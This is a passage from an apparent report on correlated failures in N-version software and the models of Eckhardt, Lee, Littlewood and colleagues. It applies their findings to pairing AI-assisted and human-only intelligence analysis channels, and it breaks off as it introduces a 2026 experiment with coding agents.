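These counts allow a rough version of Knight and Leveson's calculation. Two versions produced at least 97 per cent of all the failures. One, from UCLA, failed on about 53,500 cases, and the other, from Illinois, on about 42,000. If all twenty versions had failed independently, about 2,700 cases would have had two or more failures, nearly all of them because these two versions happened to fail together. The actual number was 21,545, about eight times as many.

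The result does not depend on the two bad versions. At least four versions failed on each of 295 cases, so even if both bad versions were among them, at least two of the other eighteen also failed. If those eighteen had failed independently, they would have produced about three such cases at most.

Walker and Caglayan also tested the versions pair by pair and rejected independence for many of the pairs. In 14 pairs, they could attribute the correlation to the same or similar misconceptions.

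One of these misconceptions affected five teams at three universities. The instrument has sensors on four faces, and the program compares each pair of faces, making six comparisons. A bad sensor should put the three comparisons that involve its face out of tolerance. Some inputs also put a fourth comparison, between two good faces, out of tolerance, and the five teams had not provided for this. Two UCLA versions wrongly declared that the whole system had failed, while a Virginia version reported no failure. One of the Illinois versions went wrong in only three of the 15 possible combinations. The same oversight did not always make the programs fail on the same cases or in the same way.

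In another 17 pairs, Walker and Caglayan found that unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same cases. The two worst versions also show this, although they belong to the group of 14. Both teams failed to set the best estimate of acceleration correctly after a system failure, but this shared mistake affected the two programs on entirely separate cases. The published counts still imply at least 18,700 joint failures, against about 2,400 expected by chance, so nearly all of these must come from mistakes that Walker and Caglayan classed as unrelated, and a count of identical faults would have missed them.

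Five teams worked at each of four universities, and staff at three sites certified the programs. Walker and Caglayan concluded that using different sites did not do enough to reduce related mistakes and was unlikely to reduce coincident failures. Housing a human-only channel in a separate agency would be the nearest equivalent, and these results give little reason to expect that this alone would do much to reduce shared errors.

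### Professionals, larger programs and better processes

The NASA experiment makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless procedure or on one peculiar problem, but it does not settle whether professional programmers would have done better. Knight and Leveson agreed that this was a limitation, since all the university experiments had used students. They suggested that students might make more random mistakes than professionals, in which case professionals would fail together more often. They also mentioned a programmer at Irvine with more than ten years' professional experience, whose program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. But one pair proves little, and nobody had run the experiment with professionals. Shared training might likewise teach intelligence analysts to avoid common errors, or it might give them the same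 blind spots.

Another remaining limitation is that the programs are small. Van der Meulen's collection largely answers the complaint that the evidence comes from one task, because it covers more than 1,500 problems, whereas earlier researchers had studied at most a few dozen programs for a single problem. But its programs were written for competitions and, as van der Meulen acknowledged, are small too.

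The critics' central conjecture, that a better process would make failures less correlated, is also untested. Brilliant and colleagues inferred from the faults in the 1986 programs that minor changes in the development environment would not help much, but that inference does not cover major changes. A proper test would compare the numbers of coincident failures in programs developed for the same application under two different processes. Knight and Leveson asked for such a test and said that no data of the kind existed. The NASA experiment was not such a test, because it changed the problem as well as the process. An agency that counted on rigorous analytic training to keep its two channels from making the same mistakes would be relying on the same conjecture.

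Knight and Leveson thought that advocates of N-version programming had to supply the proof, because manufacturers were already using it in commercial aircraft. In practice, regulators expected critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at failure rates that low, and that the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

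## Why do people who work apart fail on the same cases?

Programmers who had never met wrote versions that failed on the same cases, so contact between them cannot be the reason. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. They asked the student programmers in a questionnaire which parts had given them the most trouble, and the surprisingly similar answers support this explanation.

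Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given this idea a mathematical form in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They showed that versions written in complete isolation will still, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every case is equally hard. This holds even if the teams share no textbook or tool and nothing leaks between them.

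### What difficulty means

The model starts with all the programs that people might write to a given specification. Some of these programs are more likely to be written than others, and asking a team for a version is like drawing one at random. The difficulty of a case x, usually written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. If 100 teams each wrote a version and 30 of the versions failed on x, the difficulty of x would be about 0.3.

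Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a population of four programs. A team has a 10 per cent chance of writing the first, 20 per cent the second, 40 per cent the third and 30 per cent the fourth. The second and third programs fail on one case, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The first three fail on another, so its difficulty is 0.7. None of the four fails on the case that makes up 99 per cent of use, so its difficulty is 0.

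Difficulty depends on how people work as well as on the case. Better training or a different programming language changes which programs teams are likely to write, and therefore changes θ. θ measures how often programs fail on a case, whatever the cause. If three programs fail on a case because of unrelated bugs, the case is just as difficult as if all three had the same bug.

### How uneven difficulty makes failures correlated

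If two channels of the same kind work in complete isolation, and each fails on a particular case x with probability θ(x), then their failures on that case are independent and both fail with probability θ(x)². Someone who already knows which case it is and how hard it is learns nothing about one channel from the other's failure.

But nobody knows in advance which case will come up. The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all cases, with each case counted in proportion to how often it occurs. If E stands for an average of this kind, then

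P(one channel fails) = E[θ]

P(both channels fail) = E[θ²]

If the failures were independent overall, the second line would equal (E[θ])², the square of the average difficulty. The average of the squares is normally larger. The gap between the two is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies from case to case:

P(both channels fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every case that can come up. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant θ was probably too much to expect in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who assumes independent failures is implicitly assuming one.

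Suppose that two teams of analysts with similar training answer the same questions without talking to each other. On 90 per cent of the questions, each team has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. On the other 10 per cent, each has a 50 per cent chance. Each team is then wrong on 6.8 per cent of all questions:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068

Independence predicts that both will be wrong on 0.068², or 0.46 per cent. The true figure is 2.5 per cent, more than five times as many:

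0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0254

Nearly all of these joint failures occur on hard questions. A question has a 10 per cent chance of being hard. If the first team gets it wrong, that chance rises to 74 per cent, because hard questions account for most of the team's mistakes. The chance that the second team is also wrong therefore rises from 6.8 to 37 per cent. The teams have not communicated, but the first team's mistake is evidence that the second team faces a hard question.

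*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) shows that the argument also works with programs and cases swapped. If a program fails on one random case, it is more likely to fail on the next, because the first failure suggests that the program is bad. Likewise, if one program fails on a case, another is more likely to fail on it, because the case is probably hard.

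### When most cases are easy

Eckhardt and Lee showed that failures can be far from independent even when no case is very hard, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between cases, not on how high it is. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they made up a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. In it, 99 per cent of cases cause no version to fail, and the rest have difficulties from 1 to 10 per cent, with harder cases progressively rarer. A version then fails on about 2 cases in 10,000.

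With these numbers, two versions fail together on about 6 cases in a million, which is about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Bringing a majority vote's failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen versions with the made-up distribution, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

We can now replace the invented numbers with Knight and Leveson's results. Their 27 versions form 351 pairs, and the published counts imply that the average pair failed together on 13 of the million cases. That is about 36 times the 0.36 or so expected if the versions had failed independently. This ratio is higher than the tenfold excess in coincident failures because a case on which eight versions fail counts as one coincident failure but contains 28 failing pairs. In the model, these results mean that the standard deviation of difficulty was about five times its average.

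At most eight of the 27 versions in that experiment failed on any one case, so most of the programmers handled even the hardest cases correctly. When a case has a difficulty above one half, a majority vote is likely to be wrong, and adding more versions makes it more likely to be wrong. The hard questions in the analysts' example have a difficulty of exactly one half. A vote among any odd number of similar teams would still be wrong on half of them, so voting could not bring the overall error rate below 5 per cent.

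### Channels that find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels of different kinds, such as teams that use different programming languages or test their programs differently. Each kind has its own difficulty function, θA for one and θB for the other. If the channels work in isolation, both fail on case x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the cases gives

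P(both channels fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the channels then fail together less often than independent ones would. When both channels are of the same kind, θA and θB are identical, so the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

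Now change the analysts' example so that each team has its own hard 10 per cent, with no question hard for both. Each team is still wrong on 6.8 per cent of the questions. On the first team's hard questions, both are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, and the same goes for the second team's. On the remaining 80 per cent of questions, both are wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.02. The total is

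0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0004 = 0.0023

Joint failures fall from 2.5 to 0.23 per cent, half the rate expected if the teams failed independently, even though neither team has become more accurate. The table also includes two intermediate possibilities.

| Share of A's hard questions that are also hard for B | Chance that B is wrong when A is wrong | Questions on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
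| None | 3.4% | 0.23% |
| One in ten | 6.8% | 0.46% |
| Half | 20% | 1.4% |
| All | 37% | 2.5% |

In the second row, one in ten of A's hard questions is also hard for B, the same proportion as among all questions, so the failures are independent. Each team's error rate is 6.8 per cent in every row, so nobody could tell from the error rates which row applies. The formula would also apply to a person and a machine, provided each has a definite probability of failing on each case.

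Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real data. It was positive in the 1986 experiment and negative in an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors in programs. The reviewers call the second example rather contrived, and showing the negative correlation took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other.

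A difference in difficulty can still help when the correlation is positive. The square of θA − θB is never negative, so E[θAθB] is never greater than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. This means a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average for a pair of As and a pair of Bs. Littlewood and colleagues think that two teams or methods will always differ in some way that affects their mistakes, so they regard the original model, in which both channels find exactly the same cases hard, as the pessimistic extreme.

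That guarantee assumes nothing about which kind of channel is better, and a partner that is inaccurate enough can cancel out the benefit of being different. Suppose B has its own hard tenth as before, but is also wrong on 40 per cent of the other questions. A and B are then both wrong on 2.7 per cent of the questions, slightly worse than two As, even though their failures are negatively correlated. Conversely, two methods that are each somewhat worse than the best available may make the best pair if they fail on different questions.

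Giving the channels different information does not guarantee independence either. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a reactor with two protection programs, one that reads temperatures and one that reads pressures. Each program has its own difficult readings, but both measure the same reactor. If the events that produce difficult temperature readings also tend to produce difficult pressure readings, the programs will tend to fail together. The researchers thought some positive correlation was likely, but still considered different inputs a good way to pursue reliability.

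### Different mistakes on the same case

People can fail on the same hard case by making different mistakes. In the 1986 programs, apparently different logical errors also led to correlated failures, and Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. One programmer makes a mistake in one part and a second programmer in another, and both programs fail on the same input.

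Some of the 1986 programs mishandled radar echoes that lay almost on a straight line because they compared cosines instead of angles. Others mishandled them because their programmers had forgotten one of the two ways three points can line up. The same set of echoes could trigger both faults, so programs with different mistakes could fail on the same case.

Intelligence questions might contain special cases of this sort. If a government disguises preparations for an invasion as an exercise, one team may misread the satellite images while another trusts a planted source. A reviewer comparing their reasoning would find no common error, even though the same deception misled both teams.

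Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers these failures, whether or not the wrong answers match. If the mistakes differ, officials who compare the two assessments may at least notice a disagreement. They can't on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers must be the same.

### What testing does to shared faults

One explanation Knight and Leveson offered for the many shared faults was that compilers and tests catch the slips peculiar to one program but miss the misconceptions that programs share. If this is right, testing makes each version more reliable but does little to reduce the failures they have in common. In the original analysts' example, if a review process catches every mistake on the easy questions and none on the hard ones, each team's error rate falls from 6.8 to 5 per cent. The share of questions that both teams get wrong barely changes, from 2.54 to 2.50 per cent, so the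 ratio of that share to what independence predicts rises from five and a half to ten.

A different review process might catch mistakes on the hard questions instead. If it cut the error rate on those from 50 to 20 per cent and left the easy questions alone, each team would be wrong on 3.8 per cent of all questions, and both teams would be wrong on 0.44 per cent. The ratio of shared errors to the number expected if the teams erred independently would fall to three, so the effect of a review process on that ratio depends on which questions it catches mistakes on.

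Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, added testing to the model. In the simplest version, the testers recognise every failure they see, and the programmers repair all the faults behind those failures without creating new ones. Testing can then lower the difficulty of a case but never raise it. In principle, it could even out the differences in difficulty between cases completely, making the remaining failures independent, or it could make the differences larger. Popov and Littlewood did not know what kind of testing would reduce the variation, and left the question to future research.

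The data do not settle the question either. Littlewood and colleagues compared the 1986 experiment with the NASA one. In the 1986 experiment, combining versions seemed to improve reliability more when the individual versions were more reliable. In the NASA experiment, combining them helped less under the patterns of use in which the individual versions did better. The shared faults found in what were probably the same NASA programs were easy to detect, which also counts against the 1986 hypothesis. That hypothesis may describe some projects well, but it is not a general law.

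Popov and Littlewood did get a clear answer about using the same tests for both versions. Let ζ(x) be the difficulty of case x after testing. If each version goes through its own randomly chosen set of tests, the versions still fail independently on each particular case, and both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one randomly chosen set, the probability becomes

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

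where ξ(x, T) is the probability that a version still fails on x after going through test set T. The extra term reflects the fact that some test sets are better than others at exposing the faults that affect x. When a poor set misses such a fault in one version, it is likely to miss a similar fault in the other.

In an extreme example, every version initially fails on x, and half of the possible test sets expose the fault. If two versions are tested on separately chosen sets, the probability that both still fail on x is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25 per cent. If they share a test set, either both are repaired or neither is, so the probability is 50 per cent.

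Each program in the 1986 experiment had its own acceptance test, so a shared test cannot explain the correlation. But the programmers did share clarifications of the specification. Popov and Littlewood suggested that a shared clarification acts much like a shared test, because it changes what every version does on the cases concerned. A wrong clarification could make every version fail on those cases. Similarly, a briefing that gave an AI-assisted team and a human-only team the same mistaken explanation of the question could make both teams fail on the same cases.

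Sharing tests can still be the better choice when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run. A project can then run both sets of tests on both versions. The versions may become more alike, but testing removes more faults from each, and the pair will usually be more reliable than if each version had been tested with only one set.

Back-to-back testing, in which developers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ, cannot reveal a failure in which both versions give the same wrong answer. Popov and Littlewood worked out the worst case, in which all joint failures are identical. Testing then removes only one version's failures on inputs that the other handles correctly. Each version becomes more reliable without making the pair more reliable, and in the end the two fail on exactly the same cases. Two groups of analysts who reviewed their work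 only when they disagreed would run the same risk.

### What the models leave unknown

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that each version is drawn independently at random from the population of possible programs, and that cases arrive independently, in a pattern that does not change over time. Real teams are not random samples, and an adversary can choose when and how to act to exploit the weaknesses of the people watching it, which would change how often hard cases come up.

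The results are also averages over all possible pairs of channels, and a particular pair can differ greatly from the average. In the 1986 experiment, versions 3 and 24 did much better and versions 8 and 20 did much worse. Eckhardt and Lee explain that two versions with no failures in common do not disprove the model, just as two heads in a row do not prove that a coin is biased. But someone who has to rely on one particular pair needs to know how that pair will do, and the model can't predict that.

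The largest gap is that nobody knows how θ varies from case to case. To measure the difficulty of a single case directly, researchers would need to test many separately written versions on it. An experiment with 27 versions allows a rough estimate of the variance for one problem, but a real project has two or three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate the difficulty of a given case in practice. Difficulty is even harder to measure for analysts, because a crisis does not recur in identical form and the right answer may stay in doubt for years.

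Even when the full distribution of difficulty across cases is unknown, the probability that two channels of the same kind both fail cannot exceed the probability that one fails multiplied by the difficulty of the hardest case. For the two similar teams of analysts, this upper limit is 0.068 × 0.5, or 3.4 per cent, and the true figure is 2.5 per cent.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a related bound that uses faults instead of cases. It multiplies an upper limit on a version's failure probability by the probability of the fault most likely to be present. If a version fails on no more than 1 case in 1,000, and no particular fault appears in more than one version in ten, a pair should on average fail together on no more than 1 case in 10,000. The bound comes from a model in which each fault is present or absent independently of the others. It can be too optimistic if two different faults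 affect the same case, as some of those that Brilliant and colleagues found apparently did. Someone also has to estimate the probability of the most likely fault, usually by judgement.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest sorting the cases into classes and measuring each channel's failure rate separately for each class. Multiplying the two rates within each class, then averaging the products according to how often each class comes up, gives an estimate of how often both channels fail on the same case. The researchers expect this estimate to be too low in most applications, because the cases within a class also vary in difficulty.

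They add that the same mathematics can describe the chance that different people make the same mistake on a task. An agency with enough scored assessments could therefore try applying it to its analysts. Suppose two teams were each wrong on half of the questions that involved deception and on 2 per cent of the rest, and one question in ten involved deception. The calculation would then give a 2.5 per cent chance that both teams were wrong on the same question. The true figure would be higher if some deceptions were harder for both teams to see through than others.

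## What is a second channel worth when failures are correlated?

Even when two channels fail together more often than chance predicts, the second can still be right most of the time when the first is wrong. Several experiments with human-written programs show how much reliability extra versions add. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson listed the failure rates of an average version and of a majority vote among three versions.

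| Experiment | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three versions voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA, four universities | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly, UCLA | 0.27 | 0.20 |

In the 1986 experiment, voting eliminated about 95 per cent of failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the averages as 698 failures per million cases for one version and 37 for three, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the average set of three would have failed on only about one case in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Anyone who had assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability, but would still have had a much better system than a single program.

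The gain in the NASA experiment is harder to determine. The table implies a 30-fold improvement. But Littlewood and colleagues also give separate averages for six operating states, which the experimenters created by simulating sensor failures. The improvement in these states ranges from 2-fold to 64-fold. A plain average of the six states gives the same 0.006 for a single version but 0.00045 for three, a 13-fold improvement. Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only 4-fold.

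These estimates may differ so much because a few combinations of versions account for most of the failures. Twenty versions can form 1,140 sets of three, and only 18 of them contain both of the worst two versions. Those two failed together on about 2 per cent of cases, which alone gives the average set a failure rate of about 0.0003. That is higher than the 0.0002 in the table, so the 30-fold figure is probably too high.

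Kelly's programs gained little from voting, mainly because each failed so often rather than because their failures were correlated. If three versions each failed independently on 27 per cent of cases, a vote among them would still fail on 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent he observed.

The programs from the online competition provide a much larger sample. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to a single specification. In his thesis, van der Meulen examined pairs of programs for more than sixty problems and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. For reliable programs, adding a second one reduced failures by a factor of about 100 on average.

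This is closer to the 1986 result than it looks. The average pair of 1986 programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million, and a single version failed 54 times as often. A majority vote of three does worse than a pair that is counted as failing only when both versions fail, because the vote fails whenever any two of its versions do. The pair's advantage depends on somebody or something recognising the right answer when only one of the two is right.

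Results from one competition puzzle, "3n+1", suggest why a second program helps so much, but less than independence would predict. Of the 13,575 people who attempted it, 8,069 got it wrong the first time. Van der Meulen sorted their faulty programs by behavior into 1,012 groups, but a large share of the programs fell into just a few of them.

Results again varied widely around the averages. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues note that some sets of three versions from the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Bishop reports that 60 to 80 per cent of the NASA sets masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about one in ten reduced failures by 20 per cent or less.

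### Two channels have no majority

When an AI-assisted channel and a human-only channel disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The value of the second channel therefore depends on how well reviewers can work out where the error is.

Engineers can avoid this problem if the system has a safe state, such as a shut-down reactor or a red signal. The international safety standard IEC 61508, which van der Meulen quotes, describes two ways to use a pair of programs in such a system. Any disagreement can put the system in its safe state, or either program can trigger the safe action on its own. For systems without a safe state, the standard suggests a majority vote, with a fallback if there is no majority, such as taking the middle value or freezing the output until the programs agree again.

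With a safe state, two versions can be safer than three. Bishop compared them by supposing that each version has a probability p of containing no faults, and by assuming pessimistically that any two faulty versions share the same fault. A majority vote among three is then at risk if at least two versions are faulty, and a pair that stops on any disagreement is at risk only if both are:

P(three voting versions are unsafe) = (1 − p)²(1 + 2p)

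P(a fail-safe pair is unsafe) = (1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, these probabilities are 2.8 per cent and 1 per cent. The pair is safer because it doesn't have to find the right answer, but it causes interruptions. In 18 per cent of such pairs, exactly one version is faulty, and the system will stop every time that fault produces a wrong answer.

A government in a crisis seldom has a safe state, because waiting may be dangerous if an attack is coming and mobilising may be dangerous if one isn't. Officials can still decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. In the previous section's example, two similar teams are each wrong on 6.8 per cent of questions, and both are wrong on 2.5 per cent. If these rates are the same whether or not an attack is coming, officials who raise the alert when either team gives a warning will miss 2.5 per cent of attacks instead of 6.8, but their false alarm rate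 will rise from 6.8 to 11.1 per cent. If they wait until both teams give a warning, they will miss 11.1 per cent of attacks, and their false alarm rate will fall to 2.5 per cent.

Another option is to investigate any disagreement, as software developers do in back-to-back testing. Bishop describes a test of three versions of a reactor protection program in which researchers examined all three versions after any discrepancy and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as detected only if a majority of the versions outvoted the faulty one, and found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other.

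Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. Investigating a disagreement can reveal that the majority was wrong, which a vote cannot do. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different programs, and the reactor team also repaired faults and retested, which exposed further faults that the earlier ones had hidden. But it supports examining the reasoning of both channels when they disagree, instead of simply siding with the one with the better record.

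### What agreement proves on a yes-or-no question

Officials may be most tempted to rely on two channels when the channels agree. On a yes-or-no question, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The table compares the two similar teams with a pair that has the same error rates but fails independently.

| Outcome | Similar teams | Independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 88.9% | 86.9% |
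| Both wrong | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Disagree | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 2.8% | 0.5% |

The last row is the probability that both teams are wrong divided by the probability that they agree. For the similar teams, this is 0.0254 / 0.9147, or 2.8 per cent. Agreement is still useful, since a single team is wrong 6.8 per cent of the time. But an agreed answer is wrong about once in 36 questions, while an official who assumed independence would expect it to be wrong about once in 190.

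The similar teams also agree more often than the independent ones, although both kinds are equally accurate. Frequent agreement can therefore mean either that two channels are both reliable or that they make the same mistakes, and nobody can tell which without knowing the right answers.

The average of 2.8 per cent also combines very different results for easy and hard questions. In this example, each team has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong on an easy question and a 50 per cent chance on a hard one. When the teams agree, they are wrong about once in 2,400 times on easy questions but half the time on hard ones, so officials learn nothing from agreement on the questions where errors are most likely.

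Disagreement, however, is a good sign that a question is hard. Only one question in ten is hard, but hard questions account for 59 per cent of the disagreements. Even if officials cannot work out which team is right, they know to be less confident in either answer and may want to choose an action they can reverse.

Agreement is more informative when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the teams are asked where an attack will come and, when both are wrong, they name the same place one time in five. An agreed answer is then wrong 0.6 per cent of the time, almost as rarely as if the teams failed independently on a yes-or-no question. But this depends on the teams making different mistakes. If an adversary has planted evidence that points to one place, both teams are likely to name it.

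Even on yes-or-no questions, two channels will never agree on a wrong answer if they always err in opposite directions. Bishop found this in some pairs of faults in the reactor protection programs. One fault could only change a correct 0 to a 1, and the other could only change a correct 1 to a 0, so the two never caused a failure on the same case. If one channel's only errors were false alarms and the other's were missed threats, officials could trust any answer on which they agreed. Real analysts are unlikely to be so consistent, but a tendency to err in opposite directions would still help.

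### When one channel is much more reliable

So far the two teams have been equally accurate. If the human-only channel were much less accurate than the AI-assisted one, would it still be worth having? Suppose that over 1,000 yes-or-no questions the AI-assisted channel is wrong on 20 and the human-only channel on 200, including 10 that both get wrong.

| | AI-assisted channel right | AI-assisted channel wrong |
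|---|---|---|
| Human-only channel right | 790 | 10 |
| Human-only channel wrong | 190 | 10 |

If the failures were independent, the channels would share only 4 errors (20 × 200 / 1,000), so 10 shared errors indicate a fairly strong correlation. The human-only channel is still right on half of the questions the AI-assisted channel gets wrong.

Those 10 questions are hard to find. The channels disagree on 200 questions, and the AI-assisted channel is right on 190 of them. Officials who always side with it will be right in 95 per cent of disagreements, but they will make the same 20 errors they would have made without the human-only channel. If they always side with the human-only channel, they will make 200 errors.

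To do better, they have to judge each disagreement on its merits, and they have to do it very well. If they resolve a fraction q of the disagreements correctly, they end up with

10 + 200(1 − q)

errors, where the 10 are the questions on which both channels are wrong. This is less than 20 only if q is above 0.95. Officials who were right in 90 per cent of disagreements would make 30 errors, and would have done better to ignore the human-only channel.

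Suppose officials find 8 of the AI-assisted channel's 10 exposed errors. They reduce total errors only if they overrule the channel on fewer than 8 of the 190 questions where it was right. They will seldom be able to be this selective if the human-only team gives them only a verdict. They would need to see the team's evidence and have time to check it.

How much correlation matters here is clearer if the overlap changes while the error rates stay the same.

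| Errors the channels share | Disagreements | Errors of the AI-assisted channel that disagreements expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 20 |
| 4 (independent) | 212 | 16 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 20 | 180 | 0 |

In the last row, the human-only channel is useless as a check but still disagrees with the AI-assisted channel 180 times. Officials would be about as busy investigating disagreements as in the first row, where the human-only channel catches every error. Judging whether a human-only team is an effective check therefore requires counting the errors it catches, not how often it objects.

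Agreement also makes an answer slightly more reliable. The channels agree on 800 questions and are wrong on 10 of them, so an agreed answer is wrong 1.25 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the AI-assisted channel alone. The other channel is wrong on one question in five, so its agreement cannot add much confidence.

### Several channels or one better one?

A second channel takes money and people that an organisation could use to improve the first. Software engineers have argued over this choice since the 1980s. Les Hatton concluded in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) that several versions running in parallel are significantly better than even a state-of-the-art single version, and are cost-effective in the long run, especially if failure is expensive.

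Hatton compared two ratios: how much more reliable a state-of-the-art program is than an ordinary one, and how much more reliable a vote among ordinary programs is than one of them alone. If voting makes a system 19 times as reliable, as in the 1986 experiment, and spending the same money on one program makes it only 5 times as reliable, voting is the better investment. Hatton thought voting had the higher ratio even with correlated failures, and that its advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

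Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether the advantage would grow as versions improved. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of the 1986 versions one at a time and recalculated the gain from voting. It fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten, which on the whole supports Hatton. The NASA data suggest the opposite, because voting helped 64-fold and 12-fold in the two operating states where single versions failed most often, but only between 2-fold and 5-fold in the other four.

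They acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But they rejected the claim that diversity is always more cost-effective, because the trends were opposite and a developer cannot know in advance which one a new project will follow.

Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports Lui Sha's argument that a project with limited time and money should almost always spend both on one reliable implementation rather than divide them among three that vote. Pike accepts that N-version programming improves reliability, but thinks the improvement is too small to justify the cost when designers can provide fault tolerance in other ways.

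Similarly, N-version programming would not have been Knight and Leveson's first choice for making software safer. They also complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared it with alternatives such as sophisticated testing or formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program.

Separation can also cut off useful communication. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because using it would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. An agency that isolated its human-only analysts would lose a similar defence if they could no longer ask colleagues what a question meant or whether a source was sound.

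The best argument for a second version is that improving a single one becomes steadily harder. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and each later repair takes more effort and prevents fewer failures. The review cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testing may never reveal such a fault, but a second version can protect against it by giving the right answer when the first one fails.

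The review also describes a recovery-block system that professional programmers built to commercial standards. The second program masked about 70 per cent of the failures that the first would have caused alone. Two programs need not cost twice as much as one, because the developers write the requirements only once and, in this system, the second program did not have to do everything the first did. Even if the cost doubles, spending the same amount on a single program might not remove 70 per cent of its failures. Littlewood and colleagues add that a second version insures against the risk that any one development project produces an unusually bad program.

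A run-time check, a short piece of code that tests whether an answer is plausible, takes less work to write than a complete second version. Van der Meulen found that such checks reduced failures even in reliable programs, but much less than a second version did. Their benefit was also much less consistent, because whether a check matched the mistakes programmers had made was largely a matter of luck. A checklist for reviewing an intelligence assessment might have the same weakness.

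Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five techniques: voting among versions, run-time checks, testing, careful reading of the code, and automated analysis of how data moves through a program. According to Bishop, an earlier paper by the same researchers on five detection methods found that comparing versions was as good as any of the alternatives.

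That result doesn't clearly favour either side. If testing tends to miss the faults that make versions fail together, moving money between testing and voting will leave many of those failures in place, because voting cannot mask them either. The evidence on whether testing misses them is mixed. Lyu, Huang and colleagues had 34 teams write versions of a flight program for *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*, partly because there was still so little data for comparing testing and fault tolerance.

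Experience with working systems does not settle the dispute. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to a software design fault in safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. Versions in these systems had sometimes disagreed. Diversity may have prevented an accident in those cases, but a passing hardware fault or a harmless difference between two correct programs could also explain the disagreements. Nobody knows how reliable these systems would have been if their makers had spent the same money on a single version.

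Bishop adds that if the specification is wrong, any number of versions that correctly implement it will do the wrong thing. He suggests that a second protective system that works on a different principle may make more sense than a second program written to the same requirements. Two teams of analysts who answer the same badly chosen question have the same problem, however well they answer it.

An agency might have to choose between adding a second team and improving the review process for the first. In the example of the two similar teams, a review that caught most of the mistakes on hard questions would reduce one team's error rate to 3.8 per cent. With a second team and no review, both teams would be wrong on 2.5 per cent of questions and disagree on another 8.5 per cent. To achieve a lower error rate than the review, officials would have to resolve more than 85 per cent of those disagreements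 correctly. More than half of the disagreements would be on hard questions, where each team is as likely to be wrong as right.

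## Do programs written by AI systems also fail together?

The high cost of extra versions was one of the main objections to N-version programming. AI systems now write programs so cheaply that a project can have dozens of versions instead of two or three. An agency can just as easily ask several AI systems the same question and treat each answer as a separate opinion. In both cases the benefit depends on how often the systems fail together, which researchers measured in several experiments in 2026.

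### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification, word for word, to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model use files and tools. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 combinations. Like the students, the agents received 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no advice on methods.

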